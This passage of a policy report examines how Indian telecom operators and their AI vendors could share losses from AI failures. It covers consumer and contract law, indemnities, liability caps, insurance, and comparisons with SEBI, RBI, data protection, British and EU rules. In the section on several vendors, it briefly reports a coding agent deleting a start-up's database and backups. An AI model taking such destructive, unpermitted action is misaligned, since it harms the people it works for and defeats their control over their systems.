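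A shared audit cannot examine the settings one operator has chosen or how a product interacts with the rest of that operator's network. The operator would still have to test those itself, and it should keep its own right to investigate after a critical or high-severity incident. Vendors are more likely to accept that right if the contract limits it to the system that failed and the period around the failure.

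Much of what an operator can get from a supplier will depend on its bargaining power. Jio or Airtel could probably get logs and advance notice of updates from most suppliers, though perhaps not a version freeze from a global cloud company. A local internet provider on standard terms could never afford its own audit, but a decent shared report would serve as one. Without such a report, the provider can still keep its own copies of the outputs, use the product only for tasks that staff can easily check, and make sure it can switch the product off.

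## How contracts could divide the loss between operator and vendor

Logs and audits can show why a vendor's system failed, but who pays for the damage would depend on existing law and the operator's contracts. Subscribers would mostly claim under the Consumer Protection Act 2019. The operator would claim against the vendor under their contract, which the Indian Contract Act 1872 governs.

After a long outage, the operator might owe millions of subscribers a few rupees each and then try to recover one large sum from the vendor. A subscriber could in theory also sue the vendor, although the two have no contract.

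### A subscriber's claim against the operator

The Consumer Protection Act expressly includes telecom in its definition of a service, as Learning Spot's *Key Definitions under the Act* notes. Operators used to argue that telecom law barred subscribers from the consumer commissions, the tribunals that hear claims under the Act. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022 in a case involving Vodafone Idea.

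The subscriber must show a deficiency, meaning that the service fell short of what a law or the contract requires, or that the operator was negligent. If a fraud model wrongly blocks a migrant worker's SIM card for two weeks, the worker has paid for a service and not received it. It should make no difference that the operator bought the model from a vendor.

If TRAI turned the draft into a regulation, its duties to test and supervise AI would become legal requirements, and an operator that had skipped validation would find it harder to deny a deficiency. If the draft remained a set of guidelines, a subscriber could still cite it as evidence of what a careful operator does, but a commission could give it little weight.

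Proof is a bigger obstacle. *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime* (Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka, 2026) points out that the Act does not require companies that develop or deploy AI to keep detailed operational records. The draft's incident records would partly fill this gap if subscribers could obtain them.

Indian courts have sometimes eased the burden on people with claims against complex institutions. Menon and colleagues cite a 2004 case in which the Supreme Court required a hospital to prove it had taken due care of a patient who died. In a 1998 case, the Court held another hospital liable after an unqualified nurse gave a child the wrong injection, although a doctor was also at fault. The comparison is not exact, because a software vendor is not the operator's employee in the way a nurse is the hospital's. Still, because a subscriber knows nothing about the operator's vendors, a commission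 would probably expect the operator to explain what happened.

The Act excludes customers who obtain a service for a commercial purpose, unless they use it to earn a living through self-employment. A street vendor who takes orders by phone could probably complain under the Act about a blocked SIM, but a chain of clinics would probably have to rely on its contract.

An operator might try to avoid claims by stating in its subscriber terms that it isn't responsible for vendors' software. The 2019 Act newly covers unfair contracts, according to the National Consumer Helpline, a government service. A state commission can declare an unfair term void, so the operator could not rely on such a term.

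Most subscribers lose too little to bother complaining. Someone who pays ₹200 a month loses about ₹20 if service is down for three days. The Act lets a few consumers complain on behalf of many, with a commission's permission. But subscribers would more likely be compensated through TRAI's 2024 quality-of-service regulations, which require operators to give rebates or extra validity after a district-wide outage of more than 24 hours.

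Much of this is prediction, because no consumer case about AI has reached the Indian courts, according to ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026).

### A subscriber's claim against the vendor

The Act's product liability rules offer a way around the missing contract. Under them, a manufacturer or seller must compensate a consumer for harm from a defective product or a deficient service (AZB & Partners, 2025). The Act sets separate tests for manufacturers, sellers and service providers (Conventus Law). The test for manufacturers is the strictest, because a consumer who proves a defect and the resulting harm doesn't have to prove negligence.

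It is unclear whether software is a product under the 2019 Act, which defines a product as an article, goods, substance or raw material "in gaseous, liquid, or solid state", including component parts. Menon and colleagues found no court ruling that applies this definition to AI. The Supreme Court has held that packaged software counts as goods, but that ruling concerned a state sales tax, and the Act defines "goods" and "product" separately.

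Whether the software counts as a product may depend on how the operator receives it. A base station is solid, so energy-saving software inside it could count as a component. A chatbot on a cloud company's servers fits the definition badly, and its vendor would call it a service. The Act also mentions an "extended cycle" of a product. Menon and colleagues suggest that this phrase might cover systems that keep learning, but its meaning is unclear.

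*AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), a working paper from IIT Madras, presents a more optimistic view of the Act's reach. According to ThePrint's summary, model developers and data providers could count as manufacturers, and companies that use the models could count as service providers. A company that fine-tunes a model could be a seller or a service provider. The paper acknowledges that these roles overlap, but the Act is written as if a claimant can tell them apart. An operator that adapted an open-weight model for its own complaints desk might be a manufacturer, a seller and a service provider at once.

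The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt into national law by December 2026, counts software and AI systems as products, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). It also makes producers liable for defects that develop as a system learns after deployment. Menon and colleagues recommend that India amend its definition of a product in the same way.

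The Act's definition of "defect" is also a problem, because it judges a product against a standard set by a law or contract. Menon and colleagues imagine an AI baby monitor that reacts to a voice on television and tells the baby to go to another room. If no law or contract required the maker to guard against this, the monitor may not be defective under the Act. A traffic-management system that favoured a town over its villages could fall outside the definition for the same reason.

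Even if the courts treated software as a product, the Act's definition of harm would rule out most outage claims. It covers death, injury, damage to other property and related distress, but excludes commercial or economic loss. A worker who lost a day's wages could not sue the vendor for product liability. The family of someone who died after an emergency call failed might be able to, but they would have to prove that the AI caused the failure and that an earlier ambulance would have saved the person.

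The family could also sue the vendor for negligence, which Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists alongside the Act as a basis for claims about AI safety. They would have to persuade a court that the vendor owed a duty of care to people it had never dealt with. Nearly everyone else could realistically claim only against the operator.

### Damages under the Contract Act

An operator can't use consumer law against its vendor. In *Supreme Court*, Kumari (2025) reports a ruling on Poly Medicure, a medical devices company that bought a software licence from Brillio Technologies. The Supreme Court held that a company automating its operations with software is not a consumer. An operator that buys a traffic-management system is in much the same position.

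Under Section 73 of the Contract Act, when one party breaks a contract, the other can recover loss that arises naturally from the breach, or that both knew was likely when they made the contract, but not "remote and indirect" loss. A court also considers what the injured party could have done to limit the damage. An operator that watched a faulty system disable cells for a day before switching it off would recover less than one that acted within the hour.

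This rule helps only if the vendor has broken a promise. An AI system can do serious harm without any breach, for example when the vendor promised only to provide the software with reasonable skill. So the operator has to get promises that cover such harm into the contract.

### Warranties and flow-down clauses

A warranty is a promise about the system, for example that it meets a specification or complies with the law. Chambers says that disputes about predictive AI generally concern accuracy, performance obligations and liability. The traffic system is predictive AI, so its accuracy warranty deserves the most attention.

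A vendor will be reluctant to guarantee that every forecast will be right, because accuracy depends partly on the operator's data. It could more easily promise a measurable limit on how much service declines. In the earlier trial, the share of village customers with a usable connection fell from 90% to 84%. A warranty that this share would fall by no more than 3 percentage points in any group of cells would have given the operator a claim, even though average performance improved.

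An operator that relies on warranties implied by law may have none. The Sale of Goods Act, which AZB & Partners include among India's product liability laws, implies terms about quality and fitness for purpose. These might protect an operator that bought packaged software, but a cloud service is hard to call goods, and even where the Act applies, the parties can exclude the implied terms.

Flow-down clauses pass the operator's regulatory duties on to the vendor. If the contract doesn't require the vendor to keep logs or report faults, a vendor that deletes the evidence hasn't breached it. With a flow-down clause, the operator can claim against the vendor for breach of contract when the vendor's failure gets the operator into trouble with TRAI.

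The vendor's contracts with its own suppliers also need the same clause. Suppose a chatbot vendor promises an operator 30 days' notice of updates, but the company that supplies its language model promises the vendor only seven. The vendor will break its promise the first time the model changes with less than 30 days' notice. Since TRAI may alter the draft, a contract signed now should also specify who pays if the final duties cost more to meet.

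### Indemnities

To recover a loss under a warranty, the operator has to prove a breach and then satisfy section 73. An indemnity can avoid some of this dispute, because the vendor promises to cover specified losses when a specified event occurs. Operators would most want an indemnity for subscribers' claims.

Section 124 of the Contract Act defines an indemnity fairly narrowly, as a promise to save someone from loss caused by the conduct of the promisor "or by the conduct of any other person". A vendor might argue that a model's unexpected output is nobody's conduct. Courts can enforce broader promises than this, but the operator would be safer if the indemnity clause named the system's outputs as well as the vendor's acts.

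Section 125 lets the holder of an indemnity recover damages it must pay in a lawsuit, its legal costs and reasonable settlement payments. After a long outage, though, an operator would credit most subscribers without a lawsuit. The indemnity clause should therefore expressly cover payments that a regulation requires.

The operator also has to check how other contract terms affect the indemnity. If the contract caps liability at ₹40 crore and the cap covers the indemnity, an indemnity for ₹60 crore of subscriber credits is worth only ₹40 crore. Vendors usually want control of the defence in return for an indemnity. That makes sense for one big lawsuit, but an operator is unlikely to let a software company decide how to answer thousands of its customers.

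### Caps, indirect loss and service credits

A liability cap limits how much the operator can recover from the vendor, often to one year's fees. Indian courts generally uphold caps between commercial parties. In 1996, the Supreme Court enforced a clause that limited a courier's liability to a customer to $100. Contracts often exclude fraud and deliberate wrongdoing from the cap, and operators would try to exclude breaches of confidentiality and subscribers' claims as well.

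Most technology contracts also exclude indirect loss. Section 73 already does this, so the clause matters mainly for its list of examples, and companies can spend years in arbitration over how that list is worded. If the clause excludes "lost revenue, whether direct or indirect", the operator can't recover any lost revenue. If it excludes "indirect loss, including lost revenue", the operator can argue that revenue lost as a natural result of the failure is direct and therefore recoverable.

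The most expensive uncertainty is likely to be whether subscriber credits count as direct loss. The operator would argue that they follow naturally from an outage, especially since TRAI's regulations require them and a vendor of network software must know that. The vendor would argue that they result from the operator's dealings with its customers. The contract can settle this by listing subscriber credits as direct loss.

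A service credit is a discount that the vendor gives the operator when the system misses a target. It is quick to claim, and the operator doesn't have to prove how much it lost. But vendors often make service credits the only remedy for poor performance. Under a contract worth ₹40 crore a year, the monthly fee is about ₹3.3 crore, so a credit of 30% of that fee comes to about ₹1 crore, however much damage the failure did.

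Under Section 74 of the Contract Act, if the parties fix a sum in advance for a breach, the court awards reasonable compensation up to that sum. An operator therefore can't set a very large fixed payment for every outage and expect to collect all of it.

### Passing on a penalty

Suppose a vendor's update takes down an operator's network and the government then fines the operator. Indian law has no clear general rule on whether the operator can recover the fine from the vendor.

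Section 23 of the Contract Act makes an agreement void if a court regards its object as unlawful or opposed to public policy. An operator that was fined after ignoring three warnings would have a weak claim to recover the fine from its vendor, because passing on the penalty would defeat its purpose. The claim is stronger if the operator tested the system properly and the vendor hid a fault, because a vendor whose concealment led to the fine would struggle to rely on public policy.

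A penalty under the Telecommunications Act would already depend on how careful the operator was, so the vendor could argue that the penalty reflects the operator's own conduct. Section 125 of the Indian Contract Act, which covers indemnities, doesn't help the operator much either, since a fine is not damages in a lawsuit.

Operators will probably ask for an indemnity that covers penalties "to the extent the law permits" and to the extent that the vendor caused them, but they cannot count on it when they budget. The costs of investigating the failure, retesting the system and answering TRAI's questions are easier to recover and may exceed the fine.

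### Published vendor terms

Contracts between operators and AI vendors are usually confidential, so vendors' standard terms are the best public guide to what they offer. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and OpenAI have published business terms that limit their liability to about what the customer paid in the 12 months before the failure.

Amazon's customer agreement also rules out claims for lost revenue and customers. When a service is unavailable, the customer gets credits, which for Amazon's basic cloud servers rise from 10% to 100% of the affected monthly bill as availability falls. A chatbot vendor that runs on such a service can pass only these small credits on to an operator, unless it risks its own money.

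AI vendors have been more generous about copyright. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their AI's output. These promises could help an operator whose chatbot writes marketing messages, but they would not cover losses from a network outage.

Standard terms are a starting point for negotiation. A company selling an operator a ₹40 crore system expects to negotiate, while a cloud provider with thousands of small customers may refuse to change its terms. Equipment makers such as Nokia and Ericsson negotiate large network contracts individually, so their public documents reveal less about the caps they accept. An operator that buys AI as part of a network upgrade might get a higher cap than one that rents it separately, because the fees used to calculate the cap would include the price of the equipment.

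### An invented loss of ₹100 crore

All the figures in this example are invented. An operator has extended its traffic-management system from the town to several states, for a fee of ₹40 crore a year. The vendor installs an update without the testing it had promised, and service fails for three days. The losses are:

- ₹60 crore in credits to 3 crore subscribers, at ₹20 each
- ₹10 crore in repairs
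- ₹25 crore in lost revenue from business customers
- a ₹5 crore penalty

The vendor admits that it broke the contract. The operator can recover at most ₹70 crore, because the contract excludes lost revenue and the operator can't pass on the penalty. The table shows how much of the ₹100 crore loss each company would bear under different terms.

| Subscriber credits count as | Liability cap | Operator recovers | Operator bears |
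|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | ₹40 crore | ₹40 crore | ₹60 crore |
| Indirect loss | ₹40 crore | ₹10 crore | ₹90 crore |
| Direct loss | ₹120 crore | ₹70 crore | ₹30 crore |
| Indirect loss | ₹120 crore | ₹10 crore | ₹90 crore |

If the contract's definition of indirect loss covers the credits, tripling the cap to three years' fees gains the operator nothing. If the credits are direct loss, the higher cap gains the operator ₹30 crore, as would any other cap above ₹70 crore.

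Excluding lost revenue affects how much the operator recovers only if the cap is high enough. If the vendor agreed to drop the exclusion, the operator would recover ₹95 crore under the ₹120 crore cap but still only ₹40 crore under the lower cap. If service credits were the only remedy, a 30% discount on one month's fee would leave the operator to bear ₹99 crore of the loss.

A vendor has good reasons to resist a higher cap. If it makes a 20% profit on the contract, it earns ₹8 crore a year, so paying ₹70 crore would equal almost nine years of profit. If both companies think such a failure has a 1% chance each year, raising the cap from ₹40 crore to ₹120 crore adds an expected cost of ₹30 lakh a year. The vendor would probably ask for much more, because nobody has enough experience of these failures to be confident about the 1%, and one bad update could affect several customers at once.

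The companies could compromise by capping subscriber credits separately. With a general cap of ₹40 crore and a ₹60 crore cap for credits, the operator could also recover ₹70 crore here, and the vendor would never owe more than ₹100 crore.

Under any of these caps, an operator can recover only what the vendor can pay. A start-up with ₹5 crore in the bank might agree to a ₹120 crore cap because it would go bankrupt long before paying that much. For a high-risk system, an operator should ask for a parent company's guarantee or proof of insurance, or limit the system's reach so that the operator can absorb the loss itself.

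### When several vendors' systems interact

The example assumes that one vendor caused the failure and admitted it. The earlier interaction between the energy-saving feature and the traffic system shows how hard it can be to assign blame.

Suppose this interaction caused the ₹100 crore loss and subscriber credits count as direct loss. If the traffic vendor is 60% to blame, its share of the recoverable ₹70 crore is ₹42 crore, but its liability is capped at ₹40 crore. The equipment maker's share is ₹28 crore, but its liability is capped at ₹15 crore. The operator recovers ₹55 crore and bears the remaining ₹45 crore.

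If the equipment maker's and the traffic vendor's products both met their specifications, the two companies may not have broken their contracts, and the operator would bear the whole loss. The contracts may also send disputes to different arbitrators, each with power only over the companies that agreed to that arbitration. Each arbitrator could then blame the vendor outside its power, leaving the operator with nothing from either.

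Subscribers are better placed than operators to recover their losses. Menon and colleagues cite a case against Bajaj Auto in which the manufacturer, dealer, showroom and service centre were jointly and severally liable, so the consumer could collect the full sum from any of them. An operator has no such right against two vendors with separate contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain.

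AI agents add more companies to the dispute. ThePrint reports that in April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a software start-up, said a coding agent had deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds. The agent was a Cursor product running on Anthropic's Claude model. Dividing the loss would mean asking who gave the agent permission to delete backups, what safeguards Cursor had built in and why the model deleted the data. An operator that built a network agent on other companies' technology would face the same questions, and its own staff would have written some of the agent's instructions.

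Blame can be divided between companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta 70% and Google 30% responsible for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms compulsively as a child, according to ThePrint. That jury could hear the case against both companies together, but an operator has to arrange in advance for claims against it and its vendor to be heard together.

An operator's network vendors could all agree to take part in one arbitration and to accept one technical expert's findings. A lead contractor could, for a fee, take responsibility for the combined system and pursue claims against the other vendors itself. The operator could also ask two vendors to promise jointly that their products will work together. Under section 43 of the Contract Act, it could then normally enforce the whole promise against either one. Most vendors would refuse to guarantee a competitor's software,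 though they might accept a promise limited to combinations they had tested together.

Contract terms about evidence are easier to negotiate. Under the EU's directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant withholds technical evidence it was ordered to disclose. An operator could put a similar rule in its contracts: if a vendor fails to produce its logs within, say, ten days, the arbitrator will presume that the vendor's system caused the failure. A vendor with good records would have little reason to object. The rule also fits the approach of Menon and colleagues, who want liability to depend on who controls an AI system and courts to have more power to order disclosure.

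### What insurance might cover

Insurance can cover part of the loss that the contract leaves with the operator, but the usual policies were not designed for this kind of failure. Property insurance normally covers lost income only after physical damage, which a bad software update does not cause. A cyber policy may cover system failures as well as attacks, and sometimes failures at a supplier. It typically pays only after a waiting period, and often has a lower limit for supplier failures.

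If the operator's cyber policy in the invented example covered lost revenue after the first 12 hours, and the ₹25 crore loss accumulated evenly over the 72 hours, the insurer would pay about ₹21 crore. With the ₹40 crore cap and credits counted as direct loss, the operator's share would fall from ₹60 crore to ₹39 crore. The policy might not cover the subscriber credits, because many insurers exclude refunds and contractual credits. Policies also commonly exclude fines, or cover them only where the law allows.

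The vendor's professional indemnity policy covers claims that its faulty work caused a customer's loss, but it may exclude liability that the vendor has only because it agreed to it in a contract. A generous indemnity to the operator can therefore leave the vendor uninsured for whatever goes beyond its ordinary legal liability. Before relying on the policy, the operator should check its limit, its exclusions and whether claims from the vendor's other customers count towards the same limit.

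Insurers are unsure how to treat AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised, but Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those exclusions could apply to a chatbot but probably not to a model that only forecasts network traffic. Indian policies have their own wording, so an operator should ask its insurer in writing whether a wrong decision by an AI system counts as a system failure.

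An insurer that pays the operator can usually take over the operator's claim against the vendor, subject to the same liability cap. The operator should therefore tell the insurer about the cap before buying the policy, because an insurer that expected to recover its money from the vendor may otherwise dispute the operator's insurance claim. The insurer will also want to see how the operator tested the system, so the designated officer's approval file could be useful when the policy is renewed.

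## How other rules treat companies that buy AI or outsource

Other regulators had already decided who is responsible for a vendor's system before TRAI published its draft. India's financial regulators and its data protection law hold the company that uses the vendor responsible. British telecom law does too, and it also specifies what operators must obtain from suppliers by contract. The European Union (EU) gives vendors legal duties of their own.

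### SEBI's rule on AI tools

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates stockbrokers, mutual funds and other companies in the securities market. Its rule on AI, which took effect on 10 February 2025 (SCC Online, 2025), is the Indian rule closest to TRAI's accountability clause. Under regulation 16C, reprinted by TaxGuru, a company that SEBI regulates is "solely responsible" for the output of the AI tools it relies on, for the security of investors' data and for compliance with the law, whether it designed the tools or bought them. A parallel rule covers stock exchanges and clearing corporations.

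"Solely responsible" sounds stricter than "accountable". A broker could not ask SEBI to assign part of the blame for a faulty trading model to its vendor. But the rule concerns the broker's position before SEBI and does not cancel the vendor's warranty or indemnity, so the broker could still sue the vendor under their contract.

In another respect, SEBI's rule is narrower than TRAI's draft, because it covers a tool's "output" and not every outcome. If an engineer follows a model's advice to switch off a cell, as in the earlier example, a rule worded like SEBI's would clearly cover the advice but perhaps not the lost signal. SEBI's rule also covers only output that the company "relies upon or deals with", so a broker probably isn't responsible for a recommendation that its analyst rejected.

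SEBI defines AI tools broadly enough to include software that a company uses internally for compliance, management or "other business purposes", which might include payroll. Press accounts of TRAI's draft give no definition.

SEBI also knew more about the industry's AI before it assigned responsibility. *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, a memorandum to SEBI's board, says SEBI had required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report their AI systems since 2019. The reports listed uses such as surveillance, order execution, identity checks and chatbots. SEBI expected that making users of AI responsible for it would lead them to deploy it more seriously. Press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no similar reporting duty.

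If a company breaks the rule, SEBI can take any action it thinks fit, including suspending or cancelling the company's registration. A broker cannot trade for clients without registration, so losing it would be a far heavier penalty than the small fines for violating a TRAI direction.

Regulation 16C prescribes no terms for vendor contracts, but SEBI proposed more detailed guidelines in June 2025. Legal Service India reports that these would call for vendor contracts with well-defined service-level agreements, which set measurable targets for performance. ICSI, the professional body for India's company secretaries, says the guidelines would also require companies to oversee their vendors. SEBI had not issued the guidelines by mid-November 2026, when its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said they would come soon (IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026)).

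SEBI's rule has not settled who compensates investors when an algorithm gives them bad advice. Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) still raised the question on 21 November 2026, 21 months after the rule took effect.

### The Reserve Bank's contract terms

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, regulates what banks put in their contracts with vendors. Under the directions that the Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued on 28 November 2025, outsourcing does not reduce the obligations of a bank, its board or its senior managers. For important IT services, the bank's contract must also include, among other terms:

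- access to the vendor's relevant data, logs, alerts and business premises
- the bank's right to audit the vendor and its subcontractors
- the types of incident that the vendor must report to the bank
- the vendor's liability for its subcontractors' performance
- the RBI's right to inspect the vendor and its subcontractors
- the vendor's obligation to follow RBI directions about the service
- indemnities and other remedies
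- the bank's right to end the contract and move the service to another supplier.

An operator with these terms would have most of the access it needs to investigate a failure of its traffic-management system. It would not have the right to freeze the system's version or test updates in advance, because the RBI wrote the list for IT services in general. The RBI also leaves the size of indemnities and liability caps to the parties.

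The inspection clause gets around the problem TRAI has with vendors. A software company may have no licence from the regulator, but it can agree by contract to be inspected. The weakness is that the regulator is not a party to the contract, so if the vendor refused an inspection, the bank would normally have to enforce the clause or replace the vendor.

The RBI also required IT contracts that banks had already signed to comply by their next renewal or by 10 April 2026, whichever came first. The 2026 date was three years after the RBI first published its rules on outsourced IT.

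Banks must audit their vendors regularly, but they can set the frequency according to risk. Several banks may share one audit of a common vendor, and a bank may rely on a recognised certificate instead of its own audit. In both cases, each bank remains responsible for getting the assurance it needs. The RBI, however, requires companies that run payment systems to have a system audit every year, according to Business Standard's *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment system operators* (2026).

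The RBI's deadline for reporting cyber incidents is stricter than the one in the telecom rules. A bank has six hours from when its vendor detects the incident, even if the bank learns of it later. Under this rule, if the traffic-system failure had been a cyberattack, the six hours might have started with the vendor's alarm, 90 minutes before the operator learned of the problem. Banks therefore have a strong reason to insist that vendors warn them immediately.

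The RBI's list of outsourcing risks includes fines on a bank for what a service provider did or failed to do. Under its directions, a bank that outsources a financial service, such as processing loan applications, is liable to customers for any damage if their confidential information leaks. The directions' chapter on IT services requires the bank to report a leak but does not repeat the sentence about liability.

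Some Indian operators may already know these terms as vendors to banks. An operator that sells cloud or security services to a bank may have to accept RBI inspections, though the directions exclude the leased lines that carry a bank's data.

### Software that the outsourcing rules leave out

The RBI's contract terms do not cover everything that TRAI's draft would. They apply only to IT services where a disruption could seriously affect the bank, or a loss of customer data could seriously affect customers. They also exclude software that a bank acquires "on a licence or subscription basis", the vendor's upgrades to that software, and maintenance by the original equipment maker.

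If TRAI copied these exclusions, an energy-saving feature that came with a base station would probably need no special contract terms, and neither would the maker's patches for it. A contractor that ran the network with its own AI would need them. A chatbot in the vendor's cloud might or might not, since the RBI's terms apply to cloud computing but not to subscription software. That uncertainty would be awkward, because the vendor might update a rented model without telling the operator.

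On 3 December 2026, the RBI issued separate guidance on the risks of models used by banks and other financial companies. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that these companies remain accountable for the outcomes of models they obtain from outside, and should arrange independent validation even if the vendor supplies its own validation or a certificate.

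Of these rules, the RBI's guidance most resembles TRAI's draft. Both use risk tiers and human oversight, but the RBI wants the risk management committee of a company's board to approve high-risk models, while TRAI would have a designated officer approve every system. The RBI's arrangement gives high-risk models more senior attention, though board members may understand the test results less well than an engineer would.

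The RBI is also more specific about oversight. It says people should be able to override, suspend or deactivate an AI system, and reviews should check for automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. Under an earlier draft, no AI model should operate unless staff could shut it down immediately, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

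### What happened in banking

Banking offers the best Indian example of a regulator enforcing duties about vendors. In April 2024 the RBI barred Kotak Mahindra Bank from taking on new customers online and from issuing new credit cards. It had found serious deficiencies in the bank's IT over two years, including in how the bank managed vendor risk. It lifted the restrictions ten months later, in February 2025. Restrictions like these hurt a large bank more than a fine, which it can easily pay.

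Fines have been much smaller. In November 2025 the RBI fined HDFC Bank ₹91 lakh for several failings, including letting outside agents decide whether some customers met identity rules, which banks may not outsource. Press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no decisions that operators must make themselves, so an operator could apparently let a vendor's fraud model determine which SIM cards to block, subject to human oversight.

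Both cases show that the RBI will act against a bank over its handling of vendors, though neither was about a faulty AI model or proves that the RBI's contract terms prevent failures. TRAI could not easily copy the Kotak order, because the DoT holds the power to suspend or restrict an operator's licence.

Contracts also do little about many companies' dependence on one vendor. In July 2024, a ransomware attack on C-Edge Technologies, which supplies banking software, cut about 300 small Indian banks off from payment networks. Many were cooperative or regional rural banks, which the directions for commercial banks do not cover. Even a perfect indemnity would not have kept their payments running. Telecom operators that all bought the same traffic-management system could also fail together. The RBI requires commercial banks to assess this concentration risk and to keep an inventory of outsourced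 IT services, including key companies further down the supply chain.

Swaminathan J, a deputy governor of the RBI, summed up its position in *Making outsourcing work* (Business Standard, 2026), writing that contracts can divide tasks and financial liability but cannot displace a bank's obligations to its customers and regulators. He added that outside AI models can be opaque, but a bank must still be able to understand and challenge their results. A bank that couldn't explain why a vendor's model had rejected a loan application would not meet that requirement, even if the vendor had promised to pay for every error.

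### The data protection act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 will apply to operators themselves. It calls the company that decides why and how to use personal data a data fiduciary, and anyone who handles data on that company's behalf a data processor. If an operator's chatbot sends conversations to a vendor's cloud, the operator is normally the fiduciary and the vendor the processor.

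Section 8 makes the fiduciary responsible for its processor's handling of the data, "irrespective of any agreement to the contrary". The operator and vendor can agree on who pays, but the operator cannot contract out of its duty under the Act. It may use a processor only under a valid contract. The government's rules of November 2025 require the contract to provide for reasonable security safeguards, but they do not prescribe detailed access and inspection terms as the RBI does.

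The maximum penalty for failing to take reasonable safeguards is ₹250 crore, 50 times the maximum for a severe breach of a telecom authorisation. A leak from the chatbot could therefore cost an operator far more in penalties than an outage caused by the traffic system. The Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, can summon a vendor to give evidence. But the Act places the main duties on fiduciaries, so the Board would normally penalise the operator. Penalties go to the government, and the Act gives customers no right to compensation.

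These duties were not yet in force in early December 2026, as the rules gave companies 18 months to prepare, until May 2027. Business Standard's *Banks, NBFCs to reset partnership terms with fintech firms* (2026) reports that lenders were already reassessing their partnerships and contracts with fintech firms because of the coming data protection rules and draft RBI standards on data. Operators may respond similarly to TRAI's draft, particularly if they have to renegotiate the same contracts for data protection.

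### Britain's telecom security rules

Britain's rules are the closest foreign comparison because they cover telecom operators and their suppliers. The Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 have been in force since 1 October 2022. They don't mention AI, but they apply to "security compromises", which British law defines to include anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. A faulty update that cut off 60 village cells would qualify even if no attacker were involved. A fraud model that unfairly blocked migrant workers' SIM cards probably would not count as a security compromise if the network kept working.

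Regulation 7 requires an operator to take appropriate and proportionate measures to ensure, by contract, that each supplier identifies security risks in what it supplies, tells the operator about them and reduces them. The supplier must also help resolve incidents and let the operator monitor its activity on the network. Separately, the operator must have a written plan for keeping the network running if a supplier stops supplying it.

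The regulations prescribe the subjects of these terms but leave the wording to the companies. A government code of practice from December 2022 gives more detail, recommending among other terms that a supplier report a relevant security incident within 48 hours and find its root cause within 30 days. The 48-hour deadline would have been useless in the traffic-system example, where the villages lost service 50 minutes after the vendor's alarm. The 30-day deadline for finding the cause is more helpful.

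Operators do not have to follow the code, but Ofcom, the communications regulator, can make them explain why they have not. The code mainly addresses operators with annual turnover of at least £50 million and gives the largest ones the earliest deadlines. The regulations exempt the smallest companies. TRAI could also vary its requirements by company size to spare local internet providers some of the work.

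Ofcom can fine an operator up to 10% of its relevant turnover for breaching security duties. It can also demand information from other companies, including vendors, but it cannot fine a vendor under regulation 7 because that regulation places the duty on the operator. The government has more power over suppliers, although its 2022 order to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027 was addressed to operators and rested on national security.

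Unlike TRAI's clause, British law also connects accountability with liability. Someone who suffers loss because an operator breached a security duty can sue the operator, with Ofcom's consent. The operator has a defence if it took all reasonable steps and exercised due diligence. On the most plausible reading of TRAI's draft, an operator's care would also count in its favour.

A failure in December 2018 illustrates the problem that regulation 7 addresses. An expired certificate in software that Ericsson supplied to O2 stopped mobile data for O2's British customers for most of a day, and operators in other countries using the same software also had outages. The regulations might have given O2 better information and a tested fallback plan, though few operators would have thought to ask about that certificate.

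There is little public evidence yet of how well the supplier rules work. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 for being poorly prepared for a failure in its emergency call handling, but BT's own configuration error caused that failure. It is therefore still unclear how Ofcom would treat an operator that had good contracts but a careless vendor.

### The EU's division of duties

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A telecom company that bought a traffic-management system would usually be the deployer, and the vendor would be the provider.

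Under the EU's approach, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, prepare technical documents, design the system to keep logs and carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. TRAI's draft would require the operator to carry out the conformity assessment, whereas under the EU's approach a vendor with 30 customers would assess the product once for all of them.

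A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. An operator that adapted an open-weight model could not assume it was only a deployer.

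The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. This rule covers the vendor's agreements with its own suppliers, not its contract with the telecom company. It would help where a traffic-system vendor couldn't answer an operator's questions about a forecasting model supplied by another company. The Act exempts most free and open-source components from this rule, but not general-purpose AI models.

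The EU's list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in running "critical digital infrastructure", a category that covers public telecom networks. The Act's explanatory text describes such safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The traffic system may not qualify, because it moves capacity between cells mainly to run the network efficiently. A regulator could still argue that it does, because its failure could stop emergency calls.

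If the traffic system is not high-risk, neither the vendor's conformity assessment nor the written agreements are compulsory. TRAI's draft would require an assessment and an officer's approval either way. The chatbot would probably not be high-risk either, though its provider would have to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. So there is no evidence yet of how well the division of duties works for high-risk systems.

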